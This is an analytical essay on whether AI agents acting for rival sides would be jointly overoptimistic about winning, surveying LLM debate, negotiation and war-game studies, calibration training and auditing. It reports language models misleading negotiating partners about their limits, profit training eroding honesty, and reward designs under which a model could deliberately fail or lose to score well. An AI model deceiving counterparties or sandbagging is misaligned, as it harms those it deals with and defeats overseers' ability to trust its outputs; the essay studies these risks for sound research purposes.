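| Condition | Repeated contests | Visible outcomes | Truthful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
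| Calibration on the wars fought | many wars between the same two sides | of every war | not needed |
| Cross-calibration | every pair of forecasts must recur many times | of every contest | no exchange needed, but a tester must see both forecasts |
| Conversation calibration | many conversations, unless the agents have a correct common prior | after every conversation, unless the agents have a correct common prior | in every round |
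| Common prior and common knowledge of forecasts | not needed | not needed | needed if the agents learn each other's forecasts from messages |

The disagreement can persist if only one agent is honest. Suppose agent 2 claims a 0.8 chance of winning before each of the 800 disputes, whatever its report. Agent 1 then learns nothing from the claim. It gets a strong report in 500 of the disputes and wins 400 of those, so it is right to keep believing 0.8 and remains conversation-calibrated. When both reports are strong, both agents still believe 0.8, and the excess is still 0.6.

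Agent 2's record would expose the false claims, because the agent reports 0.8 every time but wins only half the disputes. But this check requires an outcome for all 800 disputes, and a dispute that ends in a settlement has no winner. Rivals also have reasons to lie that a doctor and a diagnostic model don't.

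## What do the paired forecasts of language models show?

In 2025, language models that debated each other were jointly overoptimistic by much more than private information can explain. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models of the kind behind chatbots argue opposite sides of policy questions, and asked each one to estimate its chance of winning. Only one debater can win, so the two answers are a pair of win forecasts. Developers have since released several generations of models.

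### Ten models and 240 debates

Each debate had three rounds. In every round, each debater wrote a speech and bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. Prasad and Nguyen treat the bet as a percentage chance of winning. They ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In the first, two different models debated. In the second, a model debated a copy of itself. The third was the same, except that the prompt told both copies they had exactly a 50% chance of winning. The bets were private in these three set-ups and public in the fourth.

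| Set-up | Average bet, first round | Average bet, last round | Average excess, first round | Average excess, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Copies told that their chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0 | 0.14 |

Confidence also rose during the debates with public bets. The prompt in that set-up also stated the 50% chance of winning, so a comparison with ordinary self-debates can't separate the effect of seeing the opponent's bet from the effect of being told the odds.

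### Are two high forecasts impossible?

In 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7%), both debaters ended up putting their chances of winning above 75%. This can happen when each debater has a strong closing speech that the other hasn't read, so Prasad and Nguyen are wrong to call it a logical impossibility. But two calibrated agents with different information can both put their chances at 75% in at most a third of their contests, which would be 20 of these 60 debates.

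The 37 debates in which both debaters bet above 75 are well over that limit. They produced 37 winners and 37 losers who had bet that high. In each of the other 23 debates, at most one debater did. If one did every time and always won, debaters who bet above 75 would have won 60 times out of 97, or 62%. That is the best record they could have had, and it is at least 13 percentage points below their forecasts.

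The same count alone barely rules out calibration in ordinary self-debates. Both copies ended above 75% in 21 of those 60 debates, or 35.0%, one more than the limit. Confident debaters could have won at most 60 times out of 81, or 74%.

The averages are much stronger evidence. Exactly half of all debaters win, whatever they know, so calibrated debaters' bets should average 50%. In ordinary self-debates, the models' bets averaged 64.1% in the first round and 75.2% in the last.

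Luck is not a good explanation either. Agents that are calibrated in the long run might happen to get good news on both sides unusually often in 60 debates. But the average squared excess between calibrated agents is at most 0.25, as Arieli and colleagues proved, so the average excess over 60 independent debates should typically fall within about 0.065 of zero. In ordinary self-debates it was more than four times that in the first round and almost eight times in the last. For the copies that knew their odds, the final excess of 0.14 is only about twice the typical deviation, which is weaker evidence. (The debates weren't fully independent, because the same models took part in many of them.)

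The rise in confidence is another sign of bias. A calibrated debater's forecast may go up or down as it reads more, but its average forecast has to match its win rate in every round, so the average should not rise. The average forecast rose by 10.4 points in debates between different models and by 11.1 points in debates between copies. It rose by 7.1 points even among copies that started at the correct figure.

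### What the debaters knew

The debaters had very little private information. When a debater placed its last bet, it had seen the whole debate except its opponent's closing speech. Different models may also judge the same argument differently, but copies of one model share the same way of judging.

The one-third limit is therefore generous. Suppose each debater could predict the winner from its own closing speech with 75% accuracy, and the two debaters' errors were independent. Both would then be 75% confident of winning in only 19% of debates, or about 11 out of 60. The 21 self-debates are nearly twice that figure, though only one above the limit of 20.

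The bets may not measure belief, because they were stakes with payoffs and no scoring rule rewarded the debaters for stating their real chances. If a winning bet pays in proportion to the stake, a debater with a 55% chance of winning does best by betting the maximum. Still, the copies that were told their odds opened with an average bet of 50.0, which suggests that they treated the bet as a probability. Prasad and Nguyen also report that a model's private notes sometimes didn't match its bet.

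A jury of AI models chose the winners and gave 71.7% of the wins to the side opposing the motion. A debater that knew this should have put its chance of winning at about 72% when opposing a motion and 28% when proposing one. So 50% may have been the wrong forecast for either side alone. But 72% and 28% add up to 100%, so the jury's preference can't explain an average forecast above 50%.

Some of the confidence may come from the role of advocate, since a model told to win an argument may express confidence as part of the performance. Models also tend to overrate their own answers when they have no opponent. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated each of four answers to a question, only one of which could be right. Their confidence in the four added up to more than 100% on average, however it was measured. Private information can't explain this,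 because the same model judged all four answers. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence by widely varying amounts. On one set of problems, stated confidence rose by 30 percentage points for a small Llama model and by less than one point for a larger Qwen model.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from psychology between overprecision, which is being too certain that one knows the truth, and overplacement, which is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others. A test on factual questions can detect overprecision, but it doesn't measure how a model compares itself with a rival. A model could therefore do well on such a test and still expect to beat an equally capable rival.

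### Does talking bring confidence into line?

Calibrated agents that exchange forecasts move towards agreement. Language models that discuss a question also often agree on an answer, but their confidence follows a different pattern.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) recorded the confidence of two models that debated questions about cause and effect. Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%, so whenever they began with different answers, their forecasts of being right added up to at least 120%, an excess of at least 0.2. The models did not become less confident when they defended their answers against criticism, and they usually became much more confident when they changed their answers. In 577 cases, however, the first speaker was wrong with more than 90% confidence and its partner corrected it.

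Other experiments found that agents' confidence after a discussion poorly predicted whether they were right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an agent's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with whether it was correct. Answers with a stated confidence of 60% to 70% were right 62.9% of the time, while those with 90% or more were right about 58% of the time.

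If the most confident answers are right no more often than the moderately confident ones, a listener learns little from hearing a higher stated confidence. This is a harder problem than consistent exaggeration, which Shi and colleagues showed a listener can correct.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied teams made up of copies of one model. For two of the three models, all the agents in more than half of the teams reported the same confidence before discussion. Discussion then made confidence less informative about which answers were right. On one set of hard questions, a Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it corrected itself alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after discussion. In the worst case, a Ministral model reported 98.1% average confidence on difficult arithmetic problems and got 14.4% of them right.

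The agents in these experiments worked together to find a correct answer, so their errors did not come from attempts to mislead an opponent.

### Newer models in games

No experiment since the 2025 debates appears to have recorded both sides' forecasts of victory in contests between language models. Greater general ability does not justify assuming that the bias has gone. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated their ability to solve tasks, and that newer and more capable models were not consistently better at judging it. All of them stayed overconfident after repeated failures, though some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

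Poker comes closest to the missing experiment, because each player has private cards. *Poker Arena* (2026) compares an agent's stated chance of winning with the chance that a simulation computes. It also converts words into numbers, so that a "strong" hand counts as 0.70 and a "weak" one as 0.30. If two players both call their hands strong, their forecasts add up to 1.4, an excess of 0.4, even though both may have judged their own cards correctly. But the benchmark measures only the size of each agent's errors, so its score can't separate overoptimism from pessimism. A researcher with both players' records could calculate the excess from their forecasts.

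*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) examined models' confidence as they acted on it, using a variant of chess in which one piece is secretly royal. Capturing that piece wins the game, but its owner can make another piece royal instead without telling the opponent. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures in which it gave the captured piece more than a 50% chance of being royal, and it was right once. Its Brier score over all its captures was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for a forecaster that spreads its probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces.

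This resembles the mistake in the dice game, where a player forgets that a willing opponent probably has a high roll. Joshi notes that a piece that can be captured is less likely to be the royal one. A model that doesn't account for this when estimating where the royal piece is will be most wrong when it attacks.

The result may not be typical of language models. Joshi cites a benchmark of fifteen models in which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst calibration by a wide margin. Four other configurations, with models from Google and OpenAI, showed the same pattern more weakly, but each made only 8 to 24 such captures. The experiment also has no paired forecasts to compare, because the opponent was a fixed program that made none.

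Joshi compared the same models' judgments of isolated positions with their judgments during real games. One configuration looked 28 percentage points better on isolated positions than in games, and another looked 41 points better. Good calibration on separate questions may therefore not carry over to a contest, which matters for any attempt to certify a model as calibrated.

### Negotiations and simulated crises

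In a price negotiation, the closest equivalent of a win forecast is an estimate of the worst price the other side would accept. If the buyer underestimates the seller's lowest price and the seller overestimates the buyer's highest price, they are in much the same position as two overoptimistic states. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) asks agents for this estimate as they bargain and hides it from the other side. It also asks how likely the other side is to be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Researchers could use these answers to test for joint overoptimism about the terms of a deal.

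However, accurate estimates may not be enough. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) measured what buyers and sellers believed about each other's preferences. Agents that received information about the other side's preferences scored above roughly 0.7 for accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and even those that did not receive it beat chance. Yet the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much price mattered to each agent. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a proposer that learns its opponent's strength immediately makes an offer that the opponent will accept, whereas these agents made little use of what they learned about the other side.

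In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded forecasts from both sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models, played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next action, and then both moved at the same time. Payne placed the actions on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war, with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

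| Model | Average size of error | Average of actual minus predicted action | Predictions at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |

A positive figure in the third column means that the opponent was more aggressive than the model predicted. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression, and Gemini overestimated it. Weighted by the number of predictions, the three figures average about +2 points. The models as a group therefore did not systematically underestimate their opponents' aggression, whereas the debaters as a group clearly overestimated their own chances.

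Some individual errors were very large. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened, and predicted a conventional attack on the next move. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and a random accident in the simulation turned this into full strategic nuclear war.

Those accidents gave the two sides different information. When a side used a nuclear option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the action would go further than that side had chosen, and only that side knew it was an accident. Payne asked both sides to forecast the opponent's next move, not who would win. If they had forecast their chances of victory after each accident, the games would have directly tested joint overoptimism under private information.

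Better forecasts might not have led to peace in these games. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose one in any game.

### Forecasts of real events

Evidence from real conflicts is harder to obtain, because the outcome may already be in a model's training data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models about a conflict that began after their training data ended. It also reviews earlier tests such as ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In 2024, language models did substantially worse on that benchmark than human experts. Those models were far behind the ones available in late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to how well current models forecast.

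Such rankings also only partly show how well calibrated the models are, because two models with the same Brier score can differ in how often their 80% forecasts come true.

Another earlier study, EvolveCast, found that models usually revised their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived. This fault could reduce joint overoptimism by keeping the agents closer to agreement. Suppose two agents both start at 0.5, and each then receives private news that justifies 0.8. If both move only to 0.65, their excess is 0.3 instead of 0.6.

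Language models are likely to be more overconfident on difficult questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models' confidence fell less than their accuracy as questions became harder. Its tests were not about wars, but the outcome of a war is usually hard to predict, so good calibration on easy questions would be weak evidence that a model's forecasts about a war are well calibrated.

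None of these results shows how often a current model's 80% forecasts of wars, ceasefires or coups come true. If only 70% did, a tester would need about 64 such forecasts with known outcomes before the 10-point shortfall was twice the typical sampling error. A tester could collect that many for a benchmark by mixing different kinds of political events, but few pairs of rivals would ever produce enough on their own.

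A test of one model also can't show whether two models would disagree. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) is closer to a test of this, because it adds up the probabilities that different components of an AI agent gave to rival outcomes of real events in 2026, such as the contest for a majority in the US Senate. Among the cases it lists, the totals range from about 0.86, for the stock market's return in the second half of the year, to 1.14, for the yield on US government bonds. The components had no stake in the outcomes, and their totals fell on both sides of 1. In the debates, where each model estimated its own chance of winning, the average total was 1.46 in the first round and 1.67 in the last. This contrast is consistent with a bias towards one's own side, but the tasks and models differ too much to establish one.

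No published study appears to have given two models different intelligence about the same real dispute and compared their forecasts with the outcome. Such a study would need to record the information each model had, because two governments with different secrets could reasonably estimate chances of winning that add up to more than 100%. The same total would be clear evidence of bias if it came from two copies of a model given the same transcript.

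## How much protection against war would calibration training give?

Calibration training can remove the part of joint overoptimism that comes from bias, but not the part that comes from private information. Its protection therefore depends on how large each part is, and on whether the training still works in contests unlike the ones used in training.

### Why the true probability earns the best score

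In calibration training, a model states a probability, and its reward depends on that probability and the outcome. The reward has to come from a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

Suppose an agent wins with probability p and forecasts q. Its penalty is (1 − q)² if it wins and q² if it loses. On average, the penalty is

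p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. An agent with a 0.7 chance of winning expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says 0.7, 0.25 if it says 0.9 and 0.30 if it says 1. The squaring is essential because, if the penalty were just the distance between forecast and outcome, the same agent would expect 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for saying 1, so it would do best to say it was certain to win.

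Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this rule to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens those that earn more reward. Developers usually give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. The new method, RLCR, also asks the model for its confidence and subtracts the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

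p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

The Brier penalty alone would not work, because a model can avoid it entirely by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small Qwen model with only this penalty on four sets of questions, and its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all of them. Doubling the penalty in RLCR's reward can also reduce accuracy. The expected reward of a calibrated model is then 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model earns more by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. On one set, accuracy on hard questions fell from 21.0% to 9.6%.

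An agent that takes part in a conflict and is rewarded only for the Brier score of its own win forecasts could score perfectly by predicting a loss and then losing on purpose. RLCR's reward could instead encourage fighting if a settled dispute earns nothing, since an agent with even odds would expect 0.25 from fighting and 0 from settling. Developers would have to keep the reward for forecasting separate from the decision to fight.

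### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers usually report expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, then tested it on HotpotQA and six unfamiliar question sets.

Two later studies tried to improve on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is right, training penalizes any gap between the two ratings. If the answer is wrong, it penalizes confidence in the reasoning.

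Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. This is a different obstacle, because training can only strengthen responses that a model produces, so it can rarely reward low confidence. Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence.

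| Experiment | Training | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee | correctness only | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Wang and colleagues | correctness only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 |

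The test questions differ between studies, so only figures from the same study are comparable. In all three studies, calibration training greatly reduced the error, but substantial error remained on unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that a model trained with RLCR adjusted its confidence too little for difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

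Damani and colleagues ran a test that resembles adding two opponents' estimated chances of winning. They collected different answers to the same question and added the model's confidence in each. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. After RLCR training, the totals were close to 1 on familiar questions but still exceeded 1 on unfamiliar ones.

If errors of this size appeared in win forecasts and were all overestimates, two agents that were each off by 0.03 would have an average excess of 0.06. With errors of 0.18 each, the excess would be 0.36, more than enough to close the bargaining range if each side's losses from fighting were 0.1.

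### Training on real events

The results are more encouraging for questions about future political and economic events, which are closer to war than mathematics problems are. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.062 on 1,265 new questions, for a forecast that combines seven training runs. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles and found that the improvement in calibration carried over to other kinds of test. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) note that nobody had tested whether this improvement carries over to expert tournaments or to bets with real money.

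Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, explain what such training can improve. A forecaster falls short of the best possible forecast either by missing available evidence, which they call the information gap, or by stating a probability that its evidence doesn't support, the reporting gap. They trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from a prediction market. The model searched news archives on several dates before each event was decided and received a Brier reward for each forecast.

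On new events its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it can be as high as 2.) To separate the two gaps, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained model still scored about 0.06 better. Articles the trained model found improved the scores of various models by only 0.011 to 0.016. So in this experiment, the training mainly taught the model to draw better probabilities from its evidence.

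A detail of the training algorithm can undo the benefit of a proper score. GRPO, a popular training method, compares several responses to the same question and, in its standard form, divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and the model forecasts 0.8 in one response and 0.9 in another.

- If the event happens, 0.9 has the smaller Brier penalty, by 0.03.
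- If it doesn't happen, 0.9 has the larger penalty, by 0.17.
- On average, 0.9 is worse by 0.3 × 0.17 − 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.03, so training should favour 0.8.
- Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The forecast of 0.9 then wins the comparison 70% of the time and loses it 30% of the time, so training favours 0.9.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in practice. In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO drove forecasts to the highest or lowest value available. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and about 0.04 without the division. War outcomes also depend partly on chance, so two agents with this fault might both forecast 0.99 when each had evidence that justified 0.8.

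### What training removes and what it leaves

Two evenly matched agents with the same evidence might each put their own chance of winning at 73%, as opponents did on average at the start of the 2025 debates. Their forecasts then sum to 1.46, an excess of 0.46. If training makes both agents calibrated, both forecasts fall to 50% and the excess disappears. But a government can calibrate only its own agent, and if its rival's forecast stays at 73%, an excess of 0.23 remains.

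In the 800 disputes with private reports, however, an agent wins 80% of the time after a strong report and forecasts 0.8, so its average Brier penalty is 0.16. If it forecast 0.5 after every strong report, which is the correct probability in the 200 disputes where both reports are strong, its average penalty would rise to 0.25. Calibration training would therefore push the forecast back up to 0.8 and maintain an excess of 0.6 in those 200 disputes.

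Real disagreements probably involve both bias and private information. The table shows three cases in which the two sides' combined cost of fighting is 0.3 of the prize.

| Situation | Excess before training | Excess after training | Can training open a bargaining range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, even odds, each says 0.73 | 0.46 | 0 | yes |
| Each has a favourable report that is right 60% of the time, and says 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | yes |
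| Both have strong reports in the 800 disputes, and each says 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | no |

Calibration training makes a settlement possible when bias has pushed the agents' joint overoptimism above the cost of fighting and private information alone would not have. Even then, a calibrated agent may risk war by making a low offer. Forecasting training can also add to an agent's private information. Ye and colleagues' method rewards a model for finding useful evidence, and an agent that learned to find secrets this way could widen or narrow the disagreement.

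Developers could try to add a safety margin by training agents to underestimate their chances. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize slight overconfidence more than equally slight underconfidence, and models trained with them tended to be less confident. If both agents in the 800 disputes estimated their chances at 0.65 instead of 0.8 after a strong report, the excess would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. But an agent that expects less from fighting also accepts less in a settlement. With a cost of fighting of 0.1, the smallest share it would accept falls from 0.7 to 0.55. A rival that knew this could offer less, so each government would have a reason to remove the margin from its own agent.

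### Missing outcomes and changing opponents

A trainer can score a win forecast only if the sides fight, because a settlement doesn't show who would have won. If agents with weak reports always concede, training never corrects their beliefs about their chances in a war. Training can use outcomes only from disputes that did not settle, and those may be very different from the rest.

There are also far too few wars for calibration training. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions, and even Ye and colleagues used more than a thousand events. Ye and colleagues asked for forecasts of each event on several dates, which gave them 3,965 forecasting tasks. This helped most with early forecasts, but it can't replace more wars, because several forecasts of one war still depend on a single outcome.

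Developers could train agents on as many simulated wars as they wanted, including wars over disputes that real governments would settle. But the agents would then be calibrated to the simulator rather than to real wars. If both sides trained on the same simulator and it overrated tanks, they might agree on the wrong odds, which would not in itself make them jointly overoptimistic. The danger is greater if each side builds its own simulator. If each simulator overstates its owner's chance of winning by 0.1, the two agents' estimates will add up to 0.2 too much on average, even if both agents are perfectly calibrated in simulation. Joshi's chess experiment gives another reason for caution, since some models were much better calibrated on isolated positions than in actual games.

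Opponents can also choose when to fight. Suppose an agent's defences are in good order four days out of five. It would win 90% of wars that began on those days and 40% of wars that began on the others, or 80% overall. If it can't tell the days apart, 0.8 is a calibrated forecast for a randomly chosen day. An opponent that can tell them apart will attack only on the bad days, and it will correctly give itself a 0.6 chance of winning. The two forecasts then add up to 1.4. Training on past attacks could eventually teach the defender to expect 0.4, but by then the opponent may have found a different weakness.

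### Why rivals misstate what they know

If the agents exchanged forecasts honestly, they would settle the 800 disputes, as the conversation between calibrated agents showed. But rivals have reasons to be dishonest. Fearon argued that private information leads to war only when combined with incentives to misrepresent it, because otherwise the two sides could tell each other what they know.

Suppose each agent announces its report, and the prize is then divided according to the odds. In these disputes, an agent with a weak report always faces an opponent with a strong one, so it gets nothing if it is honest. If it claims to have a strong report and its opponent believes the claim, it gets half.

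The temptation to lie also makes honest claims less useful. An agent with a strong report that hears its opponent claim the same can accept an even split or fight at a cost of 0.1. It should fight if its chance of winning is above 0.6. If nobody bluffs, its chance is 0.5. If a share b of agents with weak reports bluff, its chance is

(0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6b) / (0.4 + 0.6b),

which exceeds 0.6 once b is above one sixth. A fairly small amount of bluffing is therefore enough to make fighting attractive again, even against an opponent whose claim is true.

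Language models misstate private information when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models negotiate over goods such as rice and soap, in 320 trials per model. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and the experimenters varied who knew the other side's limit. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then rated how honest each agent had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone.

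When only one agent knew both limits, its honesty score averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, where 1 means misleading but technically true. When each agent knew only its own limit, which is closer to the position of rival states, sellers averaged between 0.96 and 1.35 and buyers between 1.45 and 1.81. In one trial, a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

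The deception didn't help the better-informed side, which usually got the smaller share of the gains, apparently because it conceded to ambitious opening offers from its less-informed opponent. The deception also rarely prevented a deal, since at least 97.5% of negotiations succeeded in every condition. A deal was easier to reach here than in a crisis, because a price acceptable to both sides always existed.

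Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, with no explicit reward or penalty for honesty. Training it as the buyer lowered its honesty score by 0.35, and training it as the seller lowered the score by up to 0.72. When one model learned to play both roles against itself, it reached fewer deals than before, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains.

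The ratings come from a single AI judge, which was also one of the models in the experiment, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results show that calibration training and training for profit can conflict. Calibration training rewards an agent for giving its developer an accurate forecast, but the agent could also learn to tell an opponent something else if training for profit rewards it.

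### Could advanced AIs disclose their way out?

If agents can prove what they know, they don't have to rely on each other's word. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers whether highly capable AI systems might avoid war this way. They could make copies of themselves for a rival to inspect, which no human leader can do.

Sometimes private information comes out just because agents are able to prove it. The strongest agents gain by proving their strength, so an opponent will take silence as a sign that an agent is not among the strongest. The next strongest then also gain by proving their strength, and so on down. Economists call this unraveling. In the 800 disputes, agents with strong reports would show them, and opponents would infer that a silent agent had a weak one.

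Unraveling can fail when an agent would give away something valuable by proving its strength. Suppose agent 1 has a secret weapon that gives it a 0.75 chance of winning, and agent 2, which doesn't know about the weapon, believes the odds are even. The excess is 0.25, more than their combined cost of 0.2. If agent 1 reveals the weapon, agent 2 can prepare a defence that actually makes the odds even. Agent 1 would then get about half the prize in a settlement, but it expects 0.65 from fighting now, so it keeps the secret. Fearon saw the same difficulty in the Russo-Japanese War. Japan could hardly have convinced Russia of its strength without weakening the plans that strength depended on.

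Clifton's answer is conditional disclosure, based on work by DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022). Agent 2 first commits not to use what it learns, and both sides commit to replacing the war with a lottery at the true odds. Agent 1 then reveals the weapon. Agent 1 expects 0.75 from the lottery and agent 2 expects 0.25, so each gets 0.1 more than it would from a war. According to Clifton, agents that can disclose conditionally and make binding commitments always have an equilibrium in which they avoid costly conflict.

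This is a strong result, but it depends on abilities that the agents may lack. Clifton lists several obstacles:

- AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or build more transparent successors.
- Developing a more transparent system takes time, and a side that did so during a race might fall behind.
- An agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that nobody could check it without running expensive simulations.
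- It may be hard to verify that a rival has disclosed its actual information.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that such conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement them in incompatible ways. Clifton also warns that making commitments more credible, but not perfectly so, could make agents more willing to issue threats.

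Inspecting a copy of an AI adviser might reveal how it reasons and what it believes about its own side's forces, but it would not reveal whether those beliefs are true. A government that wanted to bluff could give its adviser false figures and then let the rival inspect it, so the rival would also need to inspect the forces themselves.

### Inspection and mediation

Inspecting troops and weapons would do this, but it works poorly if only one side allows it. Suppose agent 1 can verify agent 2's report in the 800 disputes, while agent 2 learns nothing. When both reports are strong, agent 1 correctly says 0.5 and agent 2 still says 0.8. The excess falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which still prevents a settlement if each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If both sides inspect each other, the excess falls to zero.

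A trusted third party could examine both sides' secrets and publish only the odds or a proposed division, so neither side would learn how the other's weapons worked. Clifton describes an AI version in which copies of the two agents inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a bargain.

A mediator that can't check what agents tell it is much less useful. Suppose that in the 800 disputes it proposes an even split whenever both agents claim strong reports. An agent with a weak report will then admit it only if it still gets half the prize. But then agents with strong reports get only half in every dispute, and they expect 0.7 from war. No set of proposals can keep both kinds of agent honest and prevent war in every dispute unless fighting costs each side at least 0.3. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a similar result for trade, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite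 proved in 1983. When buyer and seller both have private information, no voluntary scheme that rewards honesty can in general guarantee that every worthwhile deal is made.

Disclosure is therefore most promising when outsiders can check a side's strength directly and revealing that strength doesn't destroy it. The size of an army may meet both conditions, but a flaw in the enemy's computer systems meets neither, because the enemy would repair the flaw as soon as it found out.

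### What an auditor should measure

The basic measurement has to be a pair of forecasts. Before each dispute, each agent should privately record its estimate of its own chance of winning if the two sides fought, along with the evidence it had.

The auditor can test for bias without observing any wars by averaging the excess over all these disputes. For calibrated agents, the average over n independent disputes is typically within 0.5/√n of zero. With 10 disputes that is 0.16, so an average excess of 0.46 would be strong evidence of bias. Detecting an average excess of 0.1 would take about 100 disputes. The auditor must include quiet disputes as well as crises, because calibrated agents can have a positive average excess in a selection of crises. The test also doesn't show which agent is biased, and it misses cases in which one agent's overconfidence cancels the other's underconfidence.

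The auditor can separate bias from private information by first giving both agents the same file on a dispute, then giving each its own side's confidential file. If the agents are jointly overoptimistic on average with the shared file, private information can't be the cause. Any change in their joint overoptimism when they receive separate files shows the effect of private information. Ye and colleagues ran a version of this test for a single forecaster by exchanging articles between models.

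The auditor should also ask each agent how its forecast would change if the opponent mobilised or rejected an offer. An agent that gives the same number in every case is ignoring what the opponent's behaviour reveals.

If the agents communicate, the auditor should check whether what each tells its rival varies with the forecast it recorded privately, not whether the two match, because a rival can correct for a steady exaggeration. Finally, the auditor should measure the excess that remains after the agents have communicated and compare it with what the two sides would lose by fighting. An average would hide the worst cases, so the auditor should report the share of disputes in which the excess is larger than the combined losses, and how that share changes if the estimate of those losses is wrong.
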